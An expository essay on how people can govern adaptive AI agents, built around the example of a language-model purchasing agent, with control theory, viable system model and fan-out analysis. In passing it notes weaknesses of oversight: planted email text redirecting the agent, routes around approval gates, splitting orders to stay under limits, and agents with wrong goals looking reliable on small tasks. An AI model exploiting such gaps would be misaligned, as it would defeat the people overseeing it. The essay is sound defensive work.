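# How People Can Govern Autonomous Systems That Adapt and Work in Many Environments

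## What does it mean to govern a system that adapts and moves between environments?

Governing an autonomous system means deciding what it may do, watching what it does, correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong, and establishing who is accountable for the result. Engineers have decades of practice at this with power plants and aircraft, whose automatic controls do much the same job year after year. Some newer systems are harder to govern because they change while people use them and move from one setting to another. The system may have changed since the people in charge approved it, or it may be working in a different setting from the one where they tested it.

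Imagine an ordinary case in which a company uses software built around a language model as its purchasing agent. The agent reads the purchasing department's email, edits the company's ordering scripts in a code repository (a shared store that keeps every version of a program), and pays suppliers from a company account. It keeps a memory of past deals, such as which suppliers delivered late. After a year, the company assigns it to a new market with unfamiliar suppliers, another currency and other laws.

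This agent is an adaptive system, meaning its behaviour changes during use through learning, stored memory, new tools or updates. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent into the language model, the "harness" (the surrounding software that handles memory, tools, credentials and approvals), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A new tool or a different way of presenting feedback can alter what the agent does without any change to the model.

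An environment is a setting where the system acts, and each environment has its own data, tools, rules and possible harms. The mailbox, the repository and the payment system are three environments, even though one agent works in all of them. If the company scores the agent on money saved, and the agent chooses actions to score well, it is also an optimising agent.

### Three kinds of change

If the agent's memory fills up with cases in which buyers approved rush orders with little scrutiny, and it starts marking more orders as urgent, the system has changed. If the price of steel doubles while the agent behaves as it always did, its surroundings have changed. When the company sends the agent into the new market, the agent and the old market may both be unchanged, but the old test results come from a different place. Rerunning the old tests could reveal that the agent now marks more orders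 as urgent, but would reveal nothing about the steel price or the new suppliers, because the agent would pass the tests just as before.

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for classifying AI systems, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, with separate scores for its adaptiveness, the dynamism of its surroundings (how often and how fast they change) and the diversity of its environment (how rich and open it is). Adaptiveness here means the ability to cope with uncertainty and change, so a machine with a few fixed responses to one kind of disturbance scores 1. Only the top of the scale requires the system to learn and become more resilient over time. The EU's AI Act uses looser wording, saying that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so its definition also covers systems that never change.

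The scheme is partly a reaction against single ladders of autonomy, which reduce all of this to one number. Porter and colleagues point out that a car at Level 3 on the car industry's ladder has a person ready to take over, but a ship at Level 3 on a maritime ladder does not. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) raises a related problem with fixed regulatory categories. They give engineers a concrete target when designing oversight, but they fit less well as systems evolve beyond their original design assumptions.

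### Supervisory control

Supervisory control, in which a person directs a machine that runs its own moment-to-moment task, is a much older idea than language models. It grew out of work on remotely operated machines. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan traces the history to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". Motors and closed-circuit television then replaced the direct linkages, so the operator could work from any distance. Navies and offshore oil companies put such arms on submarines to do the work of divers.

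A radio signal takes more than two seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth steering a robotic arm there sees every movement late. Feeding the arm's contact forces back to the operator's hand made control harder, because the delayed force destabilised the whole process. Operators could avoid this by moving the arm a little and then waiting. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the far end, letting it make limited decisions, and supervising it from Earth. The computer can then make fast corrections on the spot, and only goals and reports have to travel the distance. Sheridan adds that this arrangement helped even without a delay, because a distant person reacts too slowly to stop an arm from dropping something. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the analysis to underwater search and recovery.

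*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a spectrum from direct control, where the user moves the robot without any automated help, to supervisory control, where commands and feedback pass at a high level and the robot needs considerable intelligence to fill in the rest. The purchasing agent presents much the same problem, but the delay comes from the time people take to read rather than the time signals take to travel, since the agent can send forty emails before a buyer has read the first.

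*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compares supervisory control to a boss working with a staff. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The report describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better.

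They also give a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the computer acts on fresh information from its own sensors, with little more than general authorisation from the supervisor. Under the broad one, it may only process data for display, or turn a command into detailed steps without checking their effect. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, so may be unable to tell which of these it is doing. For example, a buyer who reads "order placed" on a screen may not know whether the agent checked that the supplier accepted the order or only sent the message.

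### In, on and above the loop

A person *in the loop* approves each act, so the purchasing agent prepares a payment and waits for a buyer to approve it. A person *on the loop* lets the agent proceed, but watches and can step in. A person *above the loop* sets the goals and limits, such as a monthly budget and a list of permitted suppliers, and does not intervene in individual purchases. Debates about autonomous weapons use "in" and "on" in much the same way: a human in the loop must initiate an attack, and a human on the loop can abort one. Being above the loop is close to the blanket authorisation of 1984.

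One company can use all three positions at once, with a buyer approving large payments, a security team watching the repository, and a finance director setting the budget. Porter and colleagues also distinguish freedom from human intervention and freedom from monitoring, which people tend to treat as the same thing. A system may work without human intervention and still need constant monitoring.

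A person's position in, above or outside the decision loop is a limited guide to what they can achieve. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes arrangements in which a person only approves decisions that the machine has in effect already made. Manheim and Homewood think this gives an automated process the appearance of human oversight. In their view, a person in the loop can contribute meaningfully only if the designers built the system to respect that person's judgement and can make the case that it does. Speed also limits what a person can do. In high-frequency trading, as *Towards Adaptive Categories* notes, decisions come too fast for meaningful intervention, so a person can realistically only be above the loop or outside it.

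### Oversight, control and governance

Manheim and Homewood draw partly on research about company boards to distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms people often use interchangeably. In their account, control is operational, which means it happens before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one. For example, a spending cap that the bank enforces on the purchasing agent is control, and a quarterly audit of the agent's purchases is oversight. They use "supervision" to cover both.

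Oversight and control depend on each other. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs some form of control to act through. For example, an alert about a strange payment prevents nothing unless somebody can freeze the payment. The boundary between oversight and control also depends on what one counts as part of the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example of a production line with a human quality inspector, managers can describe the inspector as overseeing a separate machine or as a working part of one larger system. Manheim and Homewood regard this choice as a management decision with practical consequences, as long as somebody states clearly how the supervision should work.

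Other researchers use the words differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring and intervening to reduce risk, including real-time correction. A radiologist who overrides an AI-generated report is doing oversight by that definition, but something much closer to control by Manheim and Homewood's. The EU's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, also uses the single word "oversight". The labels matter little, but the distinction is useful for asking whether anyone could have prevented a given failure or could only have found out about it. An overseer in the full sense has the authority to watch a system and to correct or stop it, and so needs both control and oversight as Manheim and Homewood define them.

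Manheim and Homewood treat supervision as one part of governance, alongside an organisation's principles and culture. Governance also includes deciding who may give the purchasing agent access to the bank account, who may revoke it, and who answers to a supplier the agent has cheated. Companies can get this wrong even with good monitoring tools. Gaube and colleagues warn of structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. For example, a junior buyer may be named in the agent's paperwork but be unable to freeze a payment.

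### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the writing on losing control of AI never explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "setting and getting" for short. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning a fair lottery doesn't count as control either, because nobody can do it reliably. Under this definition, commanding a machine matters only as a means to achieving what people want. The paper then gives four conditions.

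The people or organisation concerned must be able to set the system's goals and keep changing them. If there is a shortage, the company has to be able to tell its agent to secure parts at almost any price instead of looking for discounts.

They also need a working control loop, in which they observe the situation, decide what to do, intervene, and then check what the intervention did. They can only ever observe part of the situation. For example, a finance director who sees only monthly spending will miss a promise the agent made to a supplier by email. To decide well, people governing the system need a decent model of the environment, including the later effects of their own actions.

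The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety is that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must absorb. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks this variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts as variety. If a company's staff could block any payment but never do, the company has less variety than its procedures suggest.

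Finally, the goals of the parts must align well enough with the goals of the whole. Two goals align if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and they need to align only where they affect each other. A delivery driver's goal of learning the guitar, for example, doesn't need to serve the company. Aligning an optimising agent is hard because the measure it optimises usually leaves out some of what the company wants. If the measure is spending, choosing the cheapest supplier counts as a saving until that supplier fails to deliver. Sheridan and Hennessy recognised this difficulty in 1984. Formal control design requires an exact statement of how good performance relates to error, time and cost, and they accepted that designers of supervisory systems could not fully provide one.

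The last two conditions are in tension because rules that keep the agent aligned also take away responses it might need. For example, an agent that may never use a new supplier is safer from fraud, but it cannot buy what it needs when every approved supplier is on strike.

On this account, control is relative to a goal and to a person, so it can be lost at one level and kept at another. In Chin and colleagues' example, the delivery company does not control how the driver steers or unloads the truck, but it still gets its parcels delivered on time. Similarly, the purchasing company could lose track of individual purchases and still control its supply of parts. The reverse can also happen, as when a buyer approves every order correctly while the warehouse slowly fills with things nobody needs. A supplier that the agent wrongly drops may lose control of its own business without the purchasing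 company noticing.

This is somewhat reassuring because nobody has to control everything. But it probably holds only while low-level mistakes are reversible or small relative to the higher goal. A single low-level mistake, such as a large enough payment to a fraudster, can be a disaster for the whole company. Chin and colleagues also let the context determine what counts as "plausibly" and "reliably", so their conditions help an overseer find a weak point but don't specify how much control is enough.

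### Different evidence, different brakes

Zhu and Cai write that the environment determines what an agent can observe, what actions it can take, and what those actions lead to. The environment similarly shapes what an overseer can observe and do. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available to overseers, whether they can notice it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists. The answers differ in each environment where the purchasing agent works.

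The code repository is the easiest environment to govern because every edit leaves a "diff", a line-by-line record of what changed. Automated tests can run before the change takes effect, and a programmer can restore the earlier version. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and diffs may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account by looking at the screen. But restoring the old code does not cancel orders that a faulty script has already placed.

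Email leaves a full record too, but in ordinary language. A reviewer has to judge whether a friendly sentence commits the company to a price, and may miss that sentence when skimming two hundred messages. The company can hold outgoing drafts for approval or shut the agent out of the mailbox, but it cannot make a supplier forget a message that has already been sent. A stranger can also redirect the agent by planting text in an incoming email.

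How well a bank can control an agent's payments depends heavily on the interface the agent uses. If the agent pays through a typed interface, where each request names an operation and its details, the bank can check who is asking, reject malformed requests and log the rest. These checks are harder to apply if the agent clicks through the bank's website. Either way, the record shows the amount and the payee but not whether the invoice was genuine. A cap or a waiting period works before the money moves, while getting it back afterward depends on other people.

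A single fraud can run through email, code and payments. A false email announces new bank details, the agent updates a script to match, and the next payment goes to the thief. The email looks routine, the code change is tidy, and the payment matches the supplier's file. Asking the agent whether all went well would not help much. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing what actually happened with what the delegator wanted, which here means checking whether the real supplier received the money.

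The agent's memory complicates any attempt to stop it. Zhu and Cai distinguish stored memories from lasting authority, and the company has to deal with both. The agent's bank credentials will keep working after its memory is wiped, so the company has to revoke them separately. If it revokes only the credentials, the memory, including the false bank details, will still be there when somebody switches the agent back on.

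Moving to the new market can weaken these tools even if all of them remain in place. The emails may now be in a language the buyer reads badly, and the invoices may follow rules she does not know, so she can judge less of what is on her screen even though it shows the same columns as before. A foreign bank may also take days to answer a request to freeze a transfer.

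## What layers can human governance have, and what does each one do?

A company can divide its authority over a purchasing agent into layers that work at different speeds. At the top, people decide what the agent is for and what it must never do. Below them, other people grant it permissions and a budget in each environment, watch it while it runs, and intervene when something goes wrong. Auditors later check the results and propose changes to the rules. The table shows one way the company could arrange these layers.

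| Layer | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes and prohibitions | The board and the finance director | Months | Company results, legal advice, complaints | Individual purchases and messages |
| Permissions and budgets | The owner of each environment, such as the treasurer for the bank account | Days to weeks | Test results, past incidents, what the work requires | What the agent's permissions add up to across environments |
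| Monitoring | Automated checks, and staff who read alerts and samples | Seconds to hours | Logs, messages, payment records | Anything that leaves no record or looks ordinary |
| Intervention | A named person on call | Minutes, if that person is awake | An alert and some hurried reading | How the problem began, and what a stop will interrupt |
| Audit and revision | Internal auditors, then the owner of each rule | Quarters | Full records, supplier statements, stock counts | Events nobody recorded, and changes since the audit |

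The top layer has little effect unless the layers below can apply its decisions. For example, "Treat suppliers fairly" is a reasonable purpose, but no payment system can check it. A rule such as "Never pay into an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed by phone" is easier to check, provided that somebody records the calls.

Permissions define the agent's operating envelope, which states the actions it may take without asking and the conditions and environments in which it may take them. The people who grant permissions usually know only their own environment. For example, the treasurer may let the agent pay anyone in the supplier file, while the head of software lets it edit the script that updates that file. Each permission is sensible on its own, but together they let the agent add anyone to the file and then pay them.

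A company that can't read everything will probably monitor by exception, letting the agent proceed and calling a person only when a check raises a flag. People then don't see the problems that the checks miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb threats in chat conversations. The human controllers read samples of what the agent flagged and what it didn't, and they compare its flags with information from other sources. The purchasing company could do the same by reviewing some unflagged payments and phoning a few suppliers, which is especially useful because the calls don't depend on anything the agent wrote.

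Public descriptions of AI agents cover monitoring much better than intervention. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 6 made clear where a person or a policy could stop the agent before it acted. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment comes too late. Four documents described a checker independent of the agent, two described recovery, and one described a way for affected people to challenge the result. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls that they don't publish, but a buyer relying on these documents would learn far more about an agent's logs than about how to stop it.

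### Goals pass down, results pass up

Engineers have long arranged machines in similar layers. A hierarchical control system is a tree in which commands and goals pass down, and sensor readings and results pass up. Each layer plans over a longer period than the one below it and doesn't usually override that layer's decisions. In a factory, sensors and valves sit at the bottom, with supervisory computers above them. Production scheduling, at the top, sets how much to make this week but doesn't control the valves directly. The car that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US competition for driverless vehicles, also had separate layers for planning its mission and its movements.

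James Albus, an engineer at the US standards institute NIST, gave every node in such a tree its own perception, model of the world, and ways of judging alternatives and producing plans. Each node groups and filters what it receives before passing it up. This filtering makes the arrangement workable, since a finance director couldn't use forty emails an hour. But it also keeps a promise the agent made by email from reaching the director, who can't ask about it because nothing in the monthly report suggests it exists.

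### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a management theorist and former production controller of a steelworks, spent about thirty years studying what makes any system viable, meaning capable of independent existence. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) recalls that the idea began in 1947 in an army unit, where what he learned about individual soldiers seemed to apply to the unit as a whole. He started from Ashby's principle of requisite variety, and warned that managers who ask for a simple control that can't go wrong get one that can't work.

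Managers always face more variety than they can handle, and Beer saw two remedies. They can reduce the variety that reaches them, for example by restricting the agent to fifty approved suppliers. They can also amplify their own responses. A single instruction to hold every payment to recently changed bank details, applied automatically, replaces thousands of separate decisions. More detailed information is not enough without more ways to respond to it. Beer's example was psychiatry, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses and only a handful of treatments. A dashboard has the same weakness if it shows managers forty kinds of alert but only lets them switch the agent off.

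Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn the principle into an inequality for AI agents. The variety that people can handle, multiplied by the amplification from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They regard this as a testable design condition. It could expose a gross mismatch, such as two reviewers with no tools overseeing a thousand agents. But the variety of an agent that writes free text seems hard to measure, so the inequality probably can't settle close cases.

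*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) lists the model's five functions as operations, coordination, control, intelligence and identity. In the purchasing company, the buyers and the agent carry out operations, and a shared supplier file keeps their work coordinated. The purchasing manager provides control. Intelligence means looking outside the company, for example at steel prices or a change in the law. The board decides identity, meaning what the company is for. One person can perform several of these functions, as long as somebody performs each one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Beer didn't mean every organisation needs five departments.

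The central principle is recursion: every viable system contains other viable systems and is itself part of a larger one. Each unit therefore has the full set of functions on a smaller scale. Under this principle, when the purchasing company enters a new market, the local branch needs its own budget holder, monitoring and power to stop the agent. If the branch can only ask head office to stop the agent, it will keep buying until someone there reads the request.

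Beer also provided an alarm channel, which he called "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Telukunta and colleagues describe it as a signal of severity that skips the management hierarchy and reaches an accountable person unfiltered. Suppose a supplier phones the warehouse to say that its last three invoices are unpaid, although the records show three payments. Ordinarily, a clerk would tell a buyer, who would tell the purchasing manager, who might mention it at the end of the month. The alarm channel lets the clerk reach someone who can freeze the account that afternoon. The channel has to be reserved for serious matters, or it will fill up with routine messages. The people whose performance the alarm reflects on should also not be able to silence it.

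The evidence for the whole model is thin. Its largest trial was in Allende's Chile from 1971 to 1973. Beer accepted that nobody can prove a model of this kind, and he relied on how often he and others found organisations that fitted it. But five functions this broad will fit almost any organisation that has survived, so the fit doesn't show that the functions caused the survival. The model is more useful as a checklist for finding which functions are missing.

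### Which rules can a supervisor enforce?

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham's mathematical theory, also called supervisory control, answers a narrower question more exactly. Its supervisor is usually a program that switches permissions on and off, rather than Sheridan's human operator. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) sets out the theory roughly as follows.

We first describe the system by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "invoice arrives, payment goes out". $L$ is the set of all sequences that could physically happen. It also contains every beginning of each sequence, since those can happen too.

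Events fall into two groups. The supervisor can disable controllable events, but it has no influence over the set of uncontrollable events, $\Sigma_u$, such as a machine breaking down. After every history, the supervisor specifies which events it permits next, and its list must include all the uncontrollable ones. It can't force anything to happen, so if it permits a payment, the agent may or may not make one. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the original theory to supervisors that can force events.

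Now write the rule as a set $K$ of permitted histories, again including all their beginnings. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly these histories if and only if

$$K\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K$$

If the rule permits a history, it must also permit that history followed by any uncontrollable event that could happen next. If even one such event would break the rule, no supervisor can enforce the rule in full, however fast or clever it is.

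Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, which the cat can always use. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. In the solution that leaves them the most freedom, the supervisor shuts the mouse in as soon as the cat leaves its room, and shuts the cat in as soon as the mouse leaves. This avoids every position from which the open door could lead to a meeting.

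The purchasing company often has less control than it thinks. Suppose it gives the agent its bank credentials, and the bank carries out any payment the agent orders. Issuing the credentials was a controllable event, because the company could have refused to do it. But the company can't prevent a false invoice from arriving, and it has kept no way to refuse the payment that may follow.

The finance director then bans payments on false invoices. The ban permits the history "credentials issued, false invoice arrives" because it contains no bad payment. But a bad payment can come next, and the company can't disable it. The resulting history breaks the ban, so the condition fails. Repeating the ban in the agent's instructions may well make bad payments rarer, but nobody above the agent can enforce the ban.

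When a rule fails the condition, there is still a unique largest part of it that a supervisor can enforce. Ramadge and Wonham find this part by removing histories until the condition holds. Here, their method first removes "credentials issued, false invoice arrives", because a bad payment may follow, and then "credentials issued", because a false invoice may follow that. In the remaining histories, the agent never receives the credentials, so it never pays anyone.

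The remedy is an approval gate, where the agent must wait for permission before it acts. If a separate payment service holds the credentials and can refuse a request, payments become controllable and the condition holds. The service must also be able to recognise a bad payment. If a false invoice looks exactly like a genuine one, the service has to refuse both or approve both. So the company needs to restate the ban in terms of something the service can observe, such as "no payment to bank details that changed this month until a buyer has phoned the supplier".

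### Approvals that run out

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies this theory to agents built on language models. The model proposes an action, and a trusted program decides whether to allow it now, given everything that has happened so far. Tool results, human decisions and outside incidents count as uncontrollable events.

In Gu and Zhu's design, an action uses up its approval, so there can never be more payments than approvals. If an approval were only a note in the file saying "approved", the agent could rely on the same note for several payments. Gu and Zhu can also tie an approval to a digital fingerprint of the approved item, so that nobody can use it for a different one.

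Their main example is an agent that releases software. After a rollout starts, an incident may lead the company to freeze all releases. If the supervisor cannot refuse a later step, the release can go live during the freeze. The calculation shows that a safe release needs a step the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout begins, and splitting the rollout into two phases provides one. The purchasing company could split payments in the same way, with one step to schedule a payment and another to send it.

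They also found that the most permissive safe supervisor can interfere more than a stricter one. An agent often tries again after a refusal, and each attempt requires another call to the model. A supervisor that refuses as little as possible may let the agent reach a point where it keeps asking for something forbidden, while a stricter supervisor would have steered it away earlier. This difference can be arbitrarily large. In the release example, requiring the security scan before the tests is worthwhile only if the probability that the agent will ask for a premature release after the tests is above 43/60.

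These proofs are about a model of the system, and they apply to the real system only under certain assumptions. The agent must have no way around the gate, such as a command line from which it can call the release service directly. The program must also receive every relevant outside event before it admits the next action. And it must label actions correctly, since otherwise it might treat a request to delete the live database as a request to delete the test copy. Even then, the gate controls only which actions happen, in what order and how often, so it will admit a patch with a hidden backdoor if a human reviewer has approved it.

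### Do fixed rules fail at machine speed?

Some writers doubt that rules written in advance can govern such agents at all. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) argues that lawmakers and auditors work at a pace that suited slower systems. An agent may make thousands of decisions before anyone reviews the first. It may also comply with every rule while small shifts add up to a result that nobody wanted. Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate layer that runs alongside the agent, looks for changes in its pattern of behaviour and lets people intervene before the harm is done. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not test such a twin.

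*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) suggests that an agent's speed is not what makes it hard to govern. A gate can enforce a rule if every violation happens at a definite step that the gate can recognise and refuse. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient just by keeping a running total. It can also stop the agent from sending anything after the user has withdrawn its access. People can write both rules months ahead, and a computer can apply them as fast as the agent makes requests.

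There are other rules that a gate can't enforce at any speed. For example, it can't ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it can't recall a payment, and refusing payments would also block those that suppliers were going to confirm. The company can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "no second payment to a supplier until it has confirmed the first". This rule is stricter and will sometimes delay payment to an honest supplier.

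A third group of rules depends on meaning. For example, a person or an automated system must judge whether an email contains private information, and either can make mistakes. With the same information, a judge can usually catch more violations only by blocking more harmless messages. Ray also shows that when a refusal changes what the agent does next, records of the agent working without the gate may not show how well the gate will perform, so the company has to test the two together.

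The fixed rules that fail at machine speed are mostly those that need a person to apply them or a judgement about meaning, so the claim that fixed rules in general fail at that speed is too strong. But Rohde is right that a fixed rule includes no check on whether it still serves its purpose. If the agent learns to split a large order into six small ones on six different days, each payment stays under the daily limit and the gate works as designed. Somebody has to look at the pattern and change the rule. Rohde also calls static rules necessary but insufficient, which seems about right.

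### Which decisions should wait for a person?

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities covers how to manage the risks of AI agents. It starts from the premise that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and calls for human decisions at defined points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. At other points, people can monitor the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Singapore's media regulator lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as occasions for asking a person.

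The company needs to consider both risk and reversibility, because riskier actions aren't always harder to undo. A large shipment order is expensive, but the company can easily undo it if cancellation is free for a week. Telling a supplier what its competitor charges costs nothing, yet there is no way to take the information back. A rule based only on the amount of money would send the order to a buyer but allow the disclosure.

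Requiring human approval for every action has drawbacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of using an autonomous agent. A person who approves hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them.

The companion report's other main idea is that agents should earn their autonomy. Developers and companies relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, instead of fixing its autonomy at the start. Amazon's cloud business recommends a version in which a system also loses autonomy automatically after a security event.

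This is sensible, but it takes more evidence than people might expect. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, which assumes the payments are independent, an agent that makes 100 payments without an error could still have a true error rate of around 3 percent. That may be fine for €50 orders of printer paper, but not for €50,000 transfers. Small payments may also be a poor test for large ones, since fraudsters put more effort into large ones. So it seems best to raise the limit in steps, separately for each environment, and to remember that a change in the agent can make its record out of date. The companion report also says that its controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, not for agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goal. Good conduct on small tasks may not reveal much about agents with the wrong goal.

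### Head office or the team that owns the agent?

A company has to decide who runs the permissions, monitoring and off switch for its agents. A central office could do this for every agent, or each team could govern the agents it uses.

The best argument for leaving decisions to the teams is that they know more. A buyer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years knows that its invoices always arrive late and in the wrong format, while an analyst at head office sees only an anomaly. The buyer can also act at once. *Pathways to AGI* explains that Beer favoured local autonomy because no centre can process enough variety to direct every action in detail. Separate rules also take less work to check. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, checking two 100-state rules separately takes roughly a fiftieth of the work of checking them combined.

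The best argument for central governance is that some failures don't appear in any single team. Telukunta and colleagues argue that making one agent stable doesn't show how failures might spread among two hundred interacting agents. They divide governance into four scales: the individual agent, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and the whole fleet. By their count, 82 percent of documented agent failures in production involved more than one scale. They classified the failures using their own framework, so another group might get a different figure. The title of a 2026 finance paper, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, describes another such danger. A team may also be slow to stop an agent that is helping it meet its targets.

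*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the infrastructure they run on and oversees the whole system. That organisation can at least notice, for example, that one agent is able to both edit the supplier file and pay the suppliers in it, though it may still fail to check.

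A mixture of central and team control is probably best for most companies. The centre could hold the credentials, set the prohibitions and total limits, and look for dangerous combinations of permissions. The teams could run the daily monitoring, stop their own agents and add stricter rules. Ramadge and Wonham's theory partly supports this division. When two supervisors act together, only the events that both permit can happen, so a team's extra rules cannot loosen the centre's.

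But two sets of rules that each work well alone can block a task when combined. Suppose the treasurer's gate blocks any payment until the warehouse records a delivery, and the purchasing team's gate blocks any order to a new supplier until the agent has paid a deposit. The agent could finish the purchase with either gate alone, but with both it can never buy from a new supplier. Neither the treasurer nor the purchasing team would find the fault by checking its own rule, so someone has to test the two together before the agent starts work.

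## How many agents can people supervise?

Every approval gate and alert takes somebody's time, and a company can add agents much faster than it can add buyers to watch them. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how often each agent needs help, how long the help takes, and whether the agents tend to need it at the same time.

### Ashby's law

Ashby's principle of requisite variety limits how much an overseer can control outcomes with a given number of responses. Suppose twelve kinds of disturbance can hit a system, and an overseer sees which one has happened and picks one of three responses. The principle assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The overseer must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, so at least four outcomes remain possible however well she chooses. To get the same outcome every time, she would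 need at least twelve responses, with a different one producing that outcome for each disturbance.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, measure variety $V$ as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

$$V(\text{outcomes}) \ge V(\text{disturbances}) - V(\text{responses})$$

In the example, $\log 12 - \log 3 = \log 4$.

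Either of Beer's two remedies can lower the minimum number of outcomes from four to two. The company can amplify the overseer by giving her six responses instead of three, or it can keep her at three and narrow the agent's options so that only six kinds of disturbance can occur.

More responses help only if the overseer can tell the disturbances apart. Suppose she has twelve buttons, but her screen shows only three kinds of alert. If she always presses the same button for the same alert, at least one button again has to serve for four disturbances, and she is back to four outcomes. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's control over its surroundings is limited by how much it can distinguish or how much it can do, whichever is less.

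Narrowing the agent's options is common in software work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who decide how much the agent may do alone and forbid it from using certain code libraries before they hand over a task. They still felt they had little control over how the agent worked, partly because most relied on prompts rather than standing custom instructions. Neither prompts nor custom instructions can enforce a limit the way withholding a password can.

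The law is usually a qualitative guide when applied to AI oversight, and it does not prove that oversight must fail. Its main assumption often does not hold, because one response can deal with many disturbances. Freezing the bank account stops money from leaving whether the cause is a false invoice, a typing error or a stolen password. The remaining outcomes may also all be acceptable, such as a delivery that comes one, two or three days late. And the variety of free text is as hard to measure here as in Telukunta and colleagues' inequality. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) uses the law to criticise companies whose only oversight is an occasional audit, since an audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen says he is applying the law qualitatively, not as an information-theoretic proof.

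### Fan-out

Ashby's law doesn't account for the overseer's time. An overseer with all the right responses still can't use them on two agents at once. Robotics researchers have studied this limit as fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise before some have to wait.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Then

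$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a purchasing agent can run for 20 minutes before it needs a buyer's help, and the buyer takes 4 minutes to solve each problem. While the first agent runs, she can help five others for 4 minutes each before it needs her again, so she can supervise six agents.

Longer neglect times don't always save attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but the instructions take so long to write that the user gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but the robot usually gets less done.

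Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots. People competed for prize money in groups of eight, and each person used 18 robots to search a maze for ten targets. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle. They kept 5.1 moving when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles, and 9.1 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore varied with the robot and the maze, even though the interface stayed the same.

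In another of their tests, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. The same could happen with software if a new model works three times as fast but gets stuck just as often per task. Its questions would then arrive three times as often, and a buyer could supervise fewer agents.

Olsen and Wood also split interaction time into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out the problem, and giving the command. Choosing and remembering probably take longer as the number of robots grows. A buyer who takes 4 minutes per problem with two agents may therefore need 6 minutes with ten.

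*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds drones' waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A drone waits when the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the purchasing agents each wait an average of 4 minutes for the buyer, fan-out falls from 6 to $20/(4+4)+1 = 3.5$.

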